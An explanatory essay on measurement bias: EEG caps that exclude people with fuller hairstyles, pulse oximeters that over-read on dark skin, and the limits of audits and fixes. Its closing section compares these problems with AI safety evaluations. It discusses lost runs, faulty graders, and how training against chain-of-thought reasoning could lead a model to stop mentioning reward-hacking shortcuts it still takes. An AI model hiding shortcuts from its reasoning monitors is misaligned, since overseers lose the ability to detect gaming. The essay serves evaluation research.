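A large audit can still overlook people whose data never reached the test set. Consider an EEG model tested on 100 volunteers with flat hair and 100 with fuller hairstyles:

| | Flat hair | Fuller styles |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 100 | 100 |
| Usable recordings | 95 | 50 |
| Correct predictions | 76 | 40 |
| Accuracy on usable recordings | 80% | 80% |
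| Volunteers who got a correct prediction | 76% | 40% |

An audit of the finished dataset would find 80% accuracy in both groups. Yet someone with a fuller hairstyle would be only about half as likely as someone in the other group to get a correct result from the whole system, including the cap. Collecting ten times as many recordings in the same way wouldn't reveal this, because half of the people with fuller hairstyles would still be missing from the data.

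FDA's draft recommends that manufacturers analyse everyone enrolled and every planned pair of readings, including invalid or missing ones, and report how many were incomplete. An audit of the EEG model could likewise count an unusable recording as a failure to give a result. The log would have to start at recruitment, though, because counting from enrolment would miss volunteers whom the lab turned away over the phone.

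Counting the missing people shows that the system fails them, but not whether the model would work on their recordings. To find out, the auditor has to record them, perhaps by allowing more time for fitting or using electrodes designed for coiled hair. Some people with flat hair should wear the same electrodes to keep the comparison fair.

### When the label comes from the same sensor

Technicians sometimes check an oximeter with a functional tester, which feeds it an artificial pulse signal. They compare the reading with the value the oximeter's own calibration curve should give, so the oximeter can pass even if the curve is wrong for people with dark skin. The final draft of ISO's new standard (2025) warns that these testers can't confirm that a calibration curve is accurate. According to *Comparing pulse oximeter performance using a common functional tester*, people often use them for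 that anyway, which may give them false reassurance.

A model audit has the same flaw if one sensor supplies both the input and the label. Suppose a model uses a patient's current SpO2 reading to predict whether their oxygen will be low a minute later, and the label is "low" if the next SpO2 reading is under 90%. The oximeter is accurate on light skin and reads 2 points too high on dark skin. For simplicity, each patient's oxygen level stays constant.

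| Patient | Skin | True saturation | Oximeter reading | True state | Recorded label | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Light | 87% | 87% | Low | Low | Low |
| B | Light | 89% | 89% | Low | Low | Low |
| C | Light | 91% | 91% | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| D | Light | 95% | 95% | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| E | Dark | 87% | 89% | Low | Low | Low |
| F | Dark | 89% | 91% | Low | Normal | Normal |
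| G | Dark | 91% | 93% | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| H | Dark | 95% | 97% | Normal | Normal | Normal |

Every prediction matches the recorded label, so the model scores 100% accuracy and 100% recall in both groups in the audit. Measured against the true values, however, the model detects low oxygen in both of the light-skinned patients who have it but in only one of the two dark-skinned patients who have it. It misses patient F, and the audit counts this miss as a correct prediction.

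The audit would also penalise a better model. If another model correctly predicted "low" from patient F's breathing, the audit would count a false alarm, and the model's measured accuracy on dark skin would fall to 75%. A developer choosing between the two would keep the one that misses patient F. Adding more patients wouldn't help, because the error in the labels doesn't average out.

The auditor needs arterial blood samples, as in a device test, because a second oximeter could make the same error. Not every patient has to be sampled, but the auditor should choose patients at random within each skin tone group, or at least with known probabilities. For sleep apnea, where the usual label depends on falls in SpO2, an auditor could check whether the results change when the label uses the heart's response instead.

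Blood draws are painful, and healthy-looking patients may reasonably refuse them. An easier but partial check is to subtract 1 or 2 points from the SpO2 readings of patients with dark skin, recalculate the labels, and count how many of the model's predictions become wrong. This can show that a conclusion depends on the oximeter being accurate, but not how large the real error is, because the auditor has to choose the size of the correction.

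Reusing arterial samples that staff took for other reasons would avoid extra blood draws, but the audit would then have the same selection problem as the studies of hospital records.

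## Remedies and their limits

Fixing a sensor usually corrects more than adjusting its data later. An oximeter that reads correctly on dark skin improves every dataset recorded with it, while software that adjusts the readings afterwards has to estimate their error. But a new sensor can't correct readings that hospitals stored years ago or help people whom a lab turned away.

### New oximeters

Most oximeters use one calibration curve to turn R, the ratio of the red and infrared signals, into a reading for everyone. Medtronic's new processor, Nell-EQ, also uses other optical information about the patient. In principle, this could remove the gap in error between skin tones, whereas a more balanced calibration sample only shifts error from one group to another. FDA cleared a monitor containing the processor on May 1, 2026. Medtronic's summary for FDA, in Innolitics' *Capnostream™35 Portable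 Respiratory Monitor (PM35MN)* (2026), doesn't specify the extra information.

Philips changed its reusable finger-clip sensor, and the FDA cleared the new version on May 29 (FDA, 2026). Philips describes the change as "internal optical refinements", which could mean new LEDs, a new detector or something else. The new clip has the same model numbers as one the FDA cleared in 2006 (Innolitics, *PHILIPS SPO2 REUSABLE SENSOR, MODELS M1196A AND M1196T*), so a hospital record that gives only the model number may not show which version a patient wore.

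ChromaSense is a prototype pulse oximeter from Valencia Koomson's lab at Tufts University. According to the university's *New Pulse Oximeter Adapts to Skin Color*, it sits on the wrist and measures how the wearer's skin reflects light, then adjusts its brightness and signal processing to match. Brighter light should help with a weak pulse signal, but only the change in processing could correct a distorted ratio.

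The table gives the developers' own results from desaturation studies:

| Device | Overall error | Comparison of light and dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Medtronic Nell-EQ | 1.33% to 1.69%, depending on the study | Met the specification in every group; detailed results are in the device's labelling |
| Philips clip | 1.6% | Accuracy differed by less than 0.5% at an SaO2 of 85–100% |
| Tufts ChromaSense | 2.87% | No observable bias |

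Medtronic (2026) announced in January that its figures come from three studies with 71 volunteers, 20 of whom had dark skin. The share of dark-skinned volunteers is larger than FDA's draft asks for, but the total is less than half of the 150 volunteers in the draft. The small overall error makes a large difference between groups unlikely, but there could still be a difference of about a point, which is roughly the size of the problem in EXAKT.

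The Philips comparison has a similar weakness. HospiMedica's *Reusable Pulse Oximetry Sensor Improves Accuracy Across Skin Tones* says the comparison comes from internal testing. If "accuracy" means A_RMS, a difference of less than 0.5 points can occur even when the difference in average error is larger. Suppose readings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points in both groups and average 1.2 points too high on dark skin only. The A_RMS is then 1.5 for light skin and 1.9 for dark skin, which would fit the company's description. The comparison also leaves out saturations below 85%, where pigment tends to affect readings more.

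ChromaSense might not pass under FDA's draft rules. Its error was 1.4% in an earlier test on 50 people, but their oxygen levels were normal. Its 2.87% error in the low-oxygen test is under FDA's existing limit of 3.5% for sensors that measure reflected light. The draft rules, however, would set a 3% limit for every type of sensor and require the top of the confidence interval to be below it. In Medtronic's tests, the top of the interval was 11% to 14% above the measured error. If the same were true of ChromaSense, the top of its interval would be about 3.2% or 3.3%, and it would fail.

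Masimo (2026) announced its latest FDA clearance, for its smartSET technology, in October. Medical Device Network describes smartSET as the sensor platform behind an AI feature that monitors patients taking opioids for signs of dangerously weak breathing. That feature could be useful, but it addresses a different problem from skin tone error, so the clearance may not remedy that error.

A team at Brown University is trying to avoid the pigment instead of measuring it. Its device uses polarised light, whose waves vibrate in one direction. Light that scatters back from the top layers of skin tends to keep its polarisation, while light from deeper down loses it. By separating the two, the device can give more weight to light from below the melanin. Medicine@Brown's *cool tool* (2024) reported that a shoebox-sized version was in clinical trials and the team was working on one for the wrist. Replacing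 the LEDs with lasers is another option.

A new oximeter may not come with a published skin tone comparison. In July 2026, the FDA cleared the LifeLens Physiological Monitor, a patch that measures SpO2 among other things (FDA, 2026). LifeLens tested its oxygen readings on 29 people with a range of skin colours, but the public summary doesn't give results by skin colour.

Switching to a better oximeter can also create a new fault in a dataset. Suppose a hospital's old devices read 1.5 points too high on dark skin and the new ones don't. After the switch, the average reading for dark-skinned patients falls by 1.5 points although nobody's health has changed. A model trained on records from both periods could treat the drop as a sign of illness unless the records include which device was used.

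### Better records at collection

A lab can record most of the information missing from current datasets on a short form. For EEG, the form would cover hair type, hairstyle on the day, how much gel the cap needed and how long fitting took. For optical sensors, it would include the device model, a skin colour reading, and the body site and instrument used for that reading. These details don't improve a recording, but researchers need them to check whether the sensor worked equally well on everyone.

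A simple exclusion log has a row for everyone who gets in touch about the study, with the last stage they reached and their reason for leaving. The reason should be specific enough for the next technician to see what went wrong, such as "nine of 64 electrodes not touching the scalp after 40 minutes; box braids" rather than "poor cap fit". People who never enrol haven't agreed to let the lab keep their data, so the lab may have to settle for anonymous counts of them.

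A log of exclusions at each stage also shows which improvement would keep the most people in the dataset. In the invented EEG study of 1,000 people, 62 of the 130 people in the affected group reached the final dataset. That number would have been 87 if cap fitting had worked as well for them as for everyone else, but only about 73 if the last filter had instead removed them at the same rate as everyone else.

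For oximeters, the lab also needs arterial samples from some participants to measure the error. To estimate the difference in average error between two groups to within half a point, it needs roughly

people per group = (1.96 / 0.5)² × (SD_A² + SD_B²)

where the SDs are the spread of the error in each group, and each person gives one pair of readings. If both are 2 points, the lab needs 123 people per group. With the wider spreads that Benner's team used for hospital patients (3.80 and 4.48 points), it needs about 530. EEG has no equivalent of an arterial sample, so a lab can't calculate its error in the same way.

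### The OpenOximetry Repository

The OpenOximetry Repository is a working example of such a dataset. Fong, Lipnick and colleagues, in *Open Access Data Repository and Common Data Model for Pulse Oximeter Performance*, describe it as a database that links oximeter readings to arterial samples taken at the same moment. Its first release came from desaturation studies of healthy volunteers at the Hypoxia Lab of the University of California, San Francisco.

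The database has six tables, which cover participants, visits, oximeter readings, blood samples, devices and skin colour. Staff typically take three spectrophotometer readings at each body site and repeat them at every visit. They also record finger diameter and, at several sites, shades on the Monk Skin Tone scale. A researcher can therefore pick one oximeter model and plot its error against skin colour, which is impossible with most hospital records.

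Some visits also include the raw red and infrared signals. Manufacturers keep their calibration curves secret, so SpO2 readings alone can't be recalculated. With the raw signals, an outside team could test its own way of correcting for skin pigment, but in the first release these signals weren't synchronised with the other waveforms, which makes this harder.

The volunteers also provide data at steady oxygen saturations between 70% and 88%, which hospital data mostly lack because staff step in to raise patients' saturation. But healthy volunteers don't have the weak circulation of intensive care patients, in whom oximeters do worse. Fong and colleagues planned to add studies of patients, and designed the tables so that other teams could contribute data even if they hadn't measured everything.

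The repository may itself be missing data. Oximeter manufacturers pay the Hypoxia Lab to test their products, and the lab includes those results only if the manufacturer agrees. A company whose device did badly on dark skin has a reason to refuse. The lab also buys devices to test independently, which helps, but a new product could be missing until it goes on sale. None of the repository's six tables is for people who were turned away.

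### Subtracting the average error

When nobody can replace the sensor, the simplest correction is to subtract a fixed amount, c, from the readings of one group. This moves the average error but leaves its spread unchanged:

average of (error − c) = average error − c

SD of (error − c) = SD of error

An invented example shows why the spread of errors matters. Errors on light skin average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Readings on dark skin are 1.5 points too high on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. Staff respond to a reading of 94% or lower.

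| Skin | Points subtracted | Missed cases at a true 91% | False alarms at a true 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| Dark | 0 | 30.9% | 12.2% |
| Dark | 1.5 | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| Dark | 3 | 6.7% | 43.4% |

Subtracting the average error of 1.5 points halves the number of missed cases among dark-skinned patients, but still leaves more than twice as many as among light-skinned patients. Subtracting 3 points makes the number of missed cases equal, but causes false alarms for 43% of healthy dark-skinned patients.

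Real hospital data show the same trade-off. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli, 2022) used 218,000 pairs of oximeter and blood readings from the eICU database. The average error was 1.58 points in White patients and 2.60 in Black patients. The errors also varied more in Black patients, with 8.1% of their readings off by more than 10 points in either direction, compared with 4.9% for White patients.

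The team then treated the oximeter as an alarm for an arterial saturation below 88%. Set to go off at readings of 88% or lower, it detected 30% of low-oxygen cases in White patients and 22% in Black patients. Raising the cut-off by 2 points for Black patients alone increased their detection rate to 29.4%, but it also raised their false alarm rate from 2.8% to 4.0%, compared with 2.5% for White patients. No pair of cut-offs gave the two groups both the same detection rate and the same false alarm rate.

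A fixed correction equal to the overall difference in average error between Black and White patients would also correct too little at readings of 87% to 96%, where doctors make most of their decisions about oxygen. In these data, the difference was about 1.70 points in that range, compared with 0.93 points at readings of 97% or more and about 1 point overall.

The paper's title overstates its results. A correction that can't make two groups equal may still be worth having. A hospital might well accept 12 more false alarms per 1,000 Black patients without low oxygen in order to detect seven more of every 100 Black patients with it. It could also raise the cut-off for everyone, which would catch more cases without recording patients' race.

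Race is a poor basis for the correction. It would subtract too much for a Black patient with fairly light skin and might subtract nothing for a dark-skinned Indian patient. Patwari and colleagues also point out that American doctors have a history of using race-based adjustments to justify giving Black patients less care.

Using measured skin colour would fix the mismatch but probably not the wider spread of errors among Black patients. Patwari's team suggests that this spread arises partly because people classed as Black have a wide range of pigmentation, but the effect of pigment is probably too small to be the main reason. Pigment alone would have to add variation with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points to raise the standard deviation of the errors from 3.80 to 4.48 points, the two figures in Benner's model. In EXAKT's worst device, the error changed by 1.5 points over 90° of ITA.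 Black participants in San Francisco covered 115°, so even if half were at each end of that range, pigment would add a standard deviation of only about 1 point. The comparison is rough because these are different groups of people, but most of the extra spread seems to come from elsewhere. Patwari's team also suggests a weaker signal with more noise, which could be one source.

### Corrections that a model learns

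A learned correction can reduce the spread of errors only if its inputs can be used to identify which readings are wrong. A fixed correction makes the same adjustment for a warm, stable patient as for a cold patient in shock, while a learned one can use temperature or blood pressure to adjust their readings differently.

In *Addressing Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry*, Karli and Unluturk used the BOLD dataset to train models that estimate SaO2 from SpO2, age, sex, weight, height, race (Black or White) and the time between the oximeter reading and the blood sample. They report that the mean squared error fell from 30.76 for the raw oximeter reading to 4.72 for the best model. This is a drop in root mean squared error from about 5.5 percentage points to 2.2.

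Most of that improvement may have nothing to do with race. The paper compares a raw reading with a model that has seven inputs, and gives no result for the same model without race. Race ranked sixth of the seven inputs in how much it affected the estimates. Even a linear regression, which can do little more than shift and rescale the reading, cut the error to 16.41.

The test was also easier than use on a hospital ward would be. The team kept only patients with an SaO2 between 85% and 99%, then balanced the data so that half had low oxygen. Low oxygen is much less common on an ordinary ward, so a model trained on balanced data would probably predict it too often there. The time to the blood sample would also be missing for any patient who needs an oximeter instead of a blood test.

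In the test set, the number of Black patients with missed low oxygen fell from 219 to zero. A perfect result on such noisy measurements is suspicious. The paper doesn't explain how the team balanced the groups. If they copied some low-oxygen records before splitting the data, copies could have ended up in both the training and test sets, and the model could have memorised the answers. The paper doesn't include a test at another hospital, which would settle this.

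Sato, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a bedside-available machine learning model to predict discrepancies*, did run such a test. Their model uses only information available at the bedside to predict whether SpO2 is at least 3 points higher than SaO2. They trained it on 19,804 pairs of readings from eICU, which covers many American hospitals. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random reading with a large error than to a random reading without one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

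The model scored 0.73 on the eICU data but 0.56 on records from the Boston hospital in MIMIC-IV. After the team updated it with some of that hospital's data, it scored 0.70 on later records. The errors are therefore partly predictable, but the pattern does not transfer well between hospitals, possibly because they use different oximeters or have different practices for drawing blood. Each hospital would need its own arterial samples to adapt the model, and would need more whenever it changed its oximeters, because a correction designed for the old devices would make accurate new ones read too low.

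Sato's team proposes using the model to help decide when to take a blood sample, rather than to replace the oximeter reading with an estimate. This is a safer use for a fallible correction. Staff who relied on a wrong estimate might decide that no blood test was necessary, which is worse than the unneeded needle stick a false alert might cause.

### Reweighting and synthetic data

Reweighting makes a dataset's proportions match the population, but it doesn't make a small group's data more informative. In Patwari's data, each oximeter reading below 87% had at most 10 pairs from Native American patients. Suppose a researcher uses 10 such pairs to estimate the average error, and the errors have a standard deviation of 4 points. The margin of error is about 2.5 points, larger than the bias the researcher hopes to find. If each pair is counted ten times and the software treats them as 100 separate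 pairs, the reported margin falls to 0.8 points, even though the estimate is the same.

With nobody from a group in the data, there is nothing to reweight, and some developers may turn to synthetic data. A generator is a model that learns the patterns in real recordings and produces artificial ones. It can make a thousand new EEG recordings in an afternoon, but if it has seen only people with flat hair, it has no way to know what an electrode records through an afro. Information theorists call the general rule the data-processing inequality:

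information about the group in the synthetic data ≤ information about the group in the real data and the generator's assumptions

The assumptions can still be useful. A developer who adds noise to clean EEG recordings may get a model that copes better with poor electrode contact. A physicist can simulate light passing through skin with any amount of melanin. But someone has to check the simulation against real people, and different simulations can lead to different conclusions. The two teams that modelled oximeter error disagreed about its cause.

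Synthetic data are most misleading in a test set. If a developer darkens videos of pale faces and the pulse detector still works, the test shows only that the detector can handle darker pixels. Real melanin also weakens the pulse signal relative to the light reflected off the skin's surface. An audit that listed these videos as "dark skin" would appear to cover dark-skinned people, although the videos show none.

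### What the remedies cost

The form and the exclusion log are the cheapest remedies because they mostly take staff time and need no new equipment. A lab can start both and use them to find out whether it needs anything more expensive.

Fitting sensors properly takes longer. If half of the 130 people in the invented EEG study each needed an extra hour, the lab would spend 65 more hours, about eight working days. That is modest for a study of 1,000 people but a lot for a student with two weeks of lab time. Participants give up the same hours, and some also pay to have their hair redone. New EEG electrodes might save some of that time, but labs would have to buy them.

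Arterial samples are harder to justify because they hurt and carry a small medical risk. A study that asks 530 patients in each group for one is large, and Fong and colleagues say the expense of such work is why most patient studies have either used old records or been small. Large trials also favour large companies. Medtronic opened its own lab near the Five Points neighbourhood of Denver and recruited there through community outreach, which a small manufacturer could hardly afford.

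Detailed records also carry a privacy risk. If a dataset contains only one person with very dark skin, anyone who knows that this person took part can find their row and read their medical data. Grouping skin colours into wider bands would reduce this risk, but it would also hide the differences within dark skin that researchers need to study.

The OpenOximetry team keeps the detailed measurements, but researchers must request access and agree not to try to identify anyone. The team also replaces names with scrambled codes and shifts the dates of each participant's visits by a random number of years and days. The new dates roughly preserve the season, because skin gets darker in summer.

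## Do AI safety evaluations have similar blind spots?

AI developers and governments test language models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and their testing software can fail in some of the same ways as a body sensor. It can lose test runs, much as a quality filter loses recordings, and it can score a correct answer as wrong. Most of the documented failures come from tests of general ability, such as coding and physics. These failures are relevant to safety because safety teams use similar software and base some decisions on general ability, but they can't show how often tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, go wrong.

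### What a safety evaluation contains

A safety evaluation scores a model on a set of tasks to estimate whether it could do serious harm. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for instance, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

The tasks range from multiple-choice questions to long jobs on a computer. Test software passes each task to the model, lets it use tools such as a command line, and records every step in a transcript. A grader then scores the result. Some graders are short programs that check the answer, and others are language models that follow a marking scheme. Many transcripts include the reasoning the model writes before it answers, which researchers can search for signs of cheating.

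Evaluation errors are more dangerous when they make a model look too safe than when they make it look too dangerous. If a grader marks a successful cyberattack as a failure, the model looks less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. An oximeter that reads too high gives similar false reassurance. Marking a failed attack as a success might delay a release for no good reason. OpenAI warns in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are developers' arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

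### Languages and tasks that tests leave out

A test in English provides little evidence about how a model responds to the same request in another language. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, ran a joint exercise to find out whether and how results change with the language of the test (Singapore AISI, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which took part, says the exercise looked at how well models follow safety rules.

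The teams tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Slides from Korea AISI, South Korea's AI safety institute, list the main lessons: scoring is subjective, translation is imperfect and automatic evaluation has limits. Adding languages therefore adds missing cases but also new errors, much as recruiting more dark-skinned volunteers adds misread records if the oximeter stays the same. For example, a model might seem to break a rule in one language only because the translated question was unclear.

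The network's later guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), tells evaluators to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. For a multilingual test, they would need to do this separately for each language. Suppose a grader agrees with human speakers on 95% of answers in each of nine languages and 70% in a tenth. If every language has the same number of answers, overall agreement is still 92.5%, so pooling the results hides the poor agreement in the tenth language, just as it hides an oximeter's error on dark skin.

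Automatic scoring also affects which tasks get into a test. The network warns that automation can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can score easily, even if that is only a stand-in for the ability they care about. Expert grading is slow and expensive, which makes this strongly tempting. RAND, an American research organisation, adds that traditional automatic measures fail on open-ended tasks that need a marking scheme. An evaluator who includes only machine-scorable tasks is in a similar position to an EEG lab that records only people whose hair fits the cap.

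METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared automatic scoring with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). It tested AI agents (models that can use tools and work through many steps) on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects couldn't easily use as it was, because of problems with testing, formatting or general quality. METR concluded that automatic scoring may overestimate how well agents do in practice.

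A follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), reached a similar conclusion about a widely used coding test. METR cautioned that the agents had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, and that better prompting might fix many of the problems. METR still considers such tests useful as one piece of evidence.

For safety purposes, overestimating a model's coding ability is less worrying than missing a dangerous ability. If no program can score a dangerous ability, tests might never include it, and comparing two ways to grade the same 18 tasks can't reveal that omission. METR's best-known results, its graph of how long a software task models can complete, have the same limitation because they come from automatically scored tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that METR lists automatic scoring among five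 systematic differences between its tasks and real work.

### Runs that fail before the model does

Some test runs end because of a fault in the software or the connection to the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, because of infrastructure issues.

Evaluators can show how much such a gap might matter by calculating two extreme scores, as *AGIBenchmark* (2026) planned to do for any run it couldn't score:

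lowest score = successes / planned runs

highest score = (successes + missing runs) / planned runs

If a model solved 334 of the 477 problems, its score would be 70%. With the 23 missing problems included, the true figure could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%. That range is narrow enough for most purposes, but it could still change the order of two closely matched models. (*AGIBenchmark* ended up with no missing runs among its 1,080, so its two scores were the same.)

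A failed run can do more damage if the software records it as something the model did. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), language models ran companies in a simulated supply chain and decided how much stock to order. When a call to a model failed, the software treated the failure as an order of zero units and logged a rule violation. This happened in 22 of the 288 calls to a DeepSeek model and in 8 calls to GPT-6 Luna. Without a separate count of failed calls, readers would have attributed these violations to the models.

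The two models' calls failed for different reasons. Luna's calls exceeded a limit of 20 requests a minute, and the failures stopped once the software stayed within it. In a second round, DeepSeek still had seven failures, each of which used the full allowance of 12,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) on hidden reasoning without producing an answer. Discarding all failed calls would therefore remove DeepSeek's longest reasoning along with Luna's rate-limit errors. The team recommends separately reporting how often a model never reached a decision.

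*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a similar mistake. In its first run, the team counted 30 episodes as failures although they had ended with connection errors. Later, the agent's vision service went offline. The agent correctly answered that its vision was down, and the grader marked this as a failure. The team now treats such episodes as inconclusive and reruns them.

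In a safety test, a crash can also make a model look good. If the question is whether an agent will delete files without permission, an agent whose connection drops will delete nothing. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how agents with tools fail, avoids this error by not counting an unscored run as a refusal or as a sensible decision to do nothing. It also reports a simple measure:

evaluation coverage = scored runs / planned runs

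Coverage is close to the inclusion probability for people in a sensor study. In the evaluation study's additional experiments, coverage was 2,062 out of 2,073, or 99.5%. The 11 missing runs hardly matter if they are scattered, but they could matter a good deal if they all came from one small experiment. Coverage is most useful when evaluators report it separately for each model and type of task.

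*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, publishes something close to the exclusion log that most EEG studies lack. The table accounts for every run of eight agents:

| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| Scored | 768 |
| Connection to the model failed after repeated attempts | 215 |
| Infrastructure cancelled the run | 108 |
| Infrastructure error during the run | 18 |
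| Error of unclear origin | 4 |
| Grader failed or gave no result | 4 |
| Usable, but the agent already had three more recent runs of the task | 65 |

The team needed 1,182 runs to get 768 scores. It filled gaps by continuing interrupted runs or starting new ones, and it chose which runs to score by completion time and status, never by result. An evaluator who chooses among repeated runs by result can pick a convenient answer, just as a manufacturer can repeat an oximeter study until the device passes.

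### Is running out of time a failure?

Timeouts are harder to classify than broken connections because either a slow model or a tight limit can cause them. *Accelerate Bench* counts them as the agent's failures. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests everyday digital work, excludes interrupted attempts, including timeouts, and retries until one run finishes without interruption.

How evaluators handle timeouts can double an agent's score. Suppose an agent finishes half of its attempts on every task, and 80% of the finished attempts are correct. Its score is 40% if timeouts count as failures and 80% if the evaluator retries until it finishes. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things, as with the EEG model whose results depended on whether unusable recordings counted. A person who gets one attempt has a 40% chance of a correct result. A safety team that wants to know what the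 model can do should probably use the 80% score, because someone trying to misuse the model can retry.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the failed runs in Terminal-Bench, a test in which agents complete tasks through the command line, ended because time ran out. The share ranged from 18% to 68% across harnesses, the programs that connect models to their tools, although different harnesses ran different sets of models.

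The team then raised the time limit to as much as 32 times the original. Under the original limit, GPT 5.4 had scored about 20 points higher with one harness than with another, and the extra time closed that gap. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, a gap of 30 points shrank to 5. The models had scored lower with the slower harness mostly because they needed more time. Buchanan and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Anthropic showing that the set-up of the test machines alone can change coding scores.

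A safety evaluator who uses a short limit could therefore underestimate what a patient attacker might achieve. Longer limits cost more, so Buchanan's team ran the extended test on only some of its agents. The team made sure that a known correct solution could run with at least one and a half times the resources it needed. It didn't recommend an ideal limit, but advised evaluators to check how much their results depend on the one they choose.

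### Faulty graders and wrong answer keys

A run that finishes can still get the wrong score. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, using answers supplied by the experts who contributed the problems. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49 of the 50, but the team at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong. The experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and once they corrected these, Astra's answers to those problems were all right.

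Rechecking only disagreements would miss some errors. If a model makes the same mistake as the expert, its answer matches the key, so nobody has a reason to check it. An accidental match is unlikely in *TheoPhysEval* because most answers are numbers that are hard to guess, but a model and an expert could copy the same wrong formula from a published paper. A careful evaluator would therefore also recheck a random sample of the answers marked correct.

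*TheoPhysEval* isn't the only physics test with such problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts found broken physics evaluations through regrading, and that models had nearly reached the maximum score on leading tests. As models improve, a test's error rate that used to be negligible can account for much of the gap between a model's score and a perfect one.

Buchanan's team found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, although people and language models had reviewed the tasks before release. In just over half of the 28, the grader didn't match the instructions. One task was to make a database query faster, but its grader also required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions didn't mention. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding test, are also defective.

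Twelve of the 28 tasks became faulty after release because something they relied on, such as a software package or a website, changed. A hospital dataset can become faulty in the same way when the hospital replaces its oximeters. In both cases, the records look continuous even though the measurement has changed.

Repairing the tasks raised some scores by more than 10 points but barely changed the ranking of the 19 agents. The rank correlation between old and new scores was 0.958, and no agent moved more than three places. Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code climbed three places. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower because some repairs removed credit for wrong solutions.

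A faulty grader tends to take more points from a strong model than from a weak one. If a grader rejects every solution to a fraction f of the tasks, and those tasks are no harder than the others, then

recorded score = true score × (1 − f)

If f is 10%, a model that can solve 95% of the tasks scores 85.5% and loses 9.5 points, while a model that can solve 30% scores 27% and loses 3. The difference was probably larger in Terminal-Bench, because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard ones that weak agents seldom solve. This uneven loss is the nearest equivalent of differential measurement error in these studies. It is a problem for safety because a strict but faulty grader most underestimates the strongest models, which evaluators most need to measure accurately.

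The audit used language models to help find faulty tasks, but people made the final decisions. On a separate set of 34 tasks, the automated workflow flagged 14, and human reviewers confirmed 12. The reviewers also found faults the workflow missed, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible correct answers. Automated checks save work, but alone they would have left some bad answer keys in place here.

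The same model can give different results depending on which company's servers run it. The network warns that providers sometimes serve a model in a degraded form, for instance by storing its numbers less precisely to save memory, and that average scores may not reveal this. A test result that doesn't name the provider therefore leaves out a possible source of error, as does an SpO2 reading that doesn't name the oximeter.

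A test can also measure the wrong thing even if its answer key is perfect. Construct validity is how well a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences and warns that weak links between tasks and concepts can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and bad policy. If a test of "honesty" mostly measures whether a model knows the facts, a better-informed model will appear more honest. Correcting the answer key wouldn't fix this, just as checking an oximeter against its own calibration curve wouldn't show whether the curve suits the patient.

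### When training changes the written reasoning

Safety teams can use a model's written reasoning to detect when the model got a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. This works only as long as the model keeps writing about its shortcuts.

Training can interfere with this. If a model loses reward whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, it could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or just by mentioning fewer of them.

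The number of shortcuts that a reader finds in the reasoning depends on two things:

shortcuts found = shortcuts taken × share mentioned

In an invented example, a model takes 20 shortcuts in 100 tasks and mentions 18 of them. After training, it still takes 20 but mentions only 9. Researchers who count only the mentioned shortcuts would see the number halve. To notice that the model takes as many as before, they need another way to detect shortcuts, such as checking the finished work.

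Developers can accidentally expose a model's written reasoning, also called its chain of thought (CoT), to training signals. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic did this in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that it was at least the second such incident. The 8% measures how often the mistake occurred and doesn't show how much the reasoning changed as a result.

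### Where the comparison breaks down

When an oximeter and an arterial blood sample disagree, researchers trust the arterial sample. Most safety evaluations have no such reference, though some come close. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports it has booked a flight, which the evaluator can verify by checking the database for the reservation. No similar record can show whether a model would deceive its users under pressure. Human graders can judge what the model wrote, but they may disagree. Such tests are more like EEG, which also has no equivalent of an arterial sample.

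AI safety evaluation also lacks the settled rules that oximeter makers have. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. Evaluators can't yet compare a test's error with an accepted limit, as oximeter makers can with A_RMS.

The moral difference is larger. A lost test run wrongs nobody, and an evaluator can usually repeat it with some more computing time. But a student loses something when a lab turns her away because of her hair, and so does a patient whose low oxygen goes unnoticed. It would be a mistake to describe software crashes as exclusion. Untested languages are a partial exception, because people who use a model in those languages bear the risk if its safety training works less well there.

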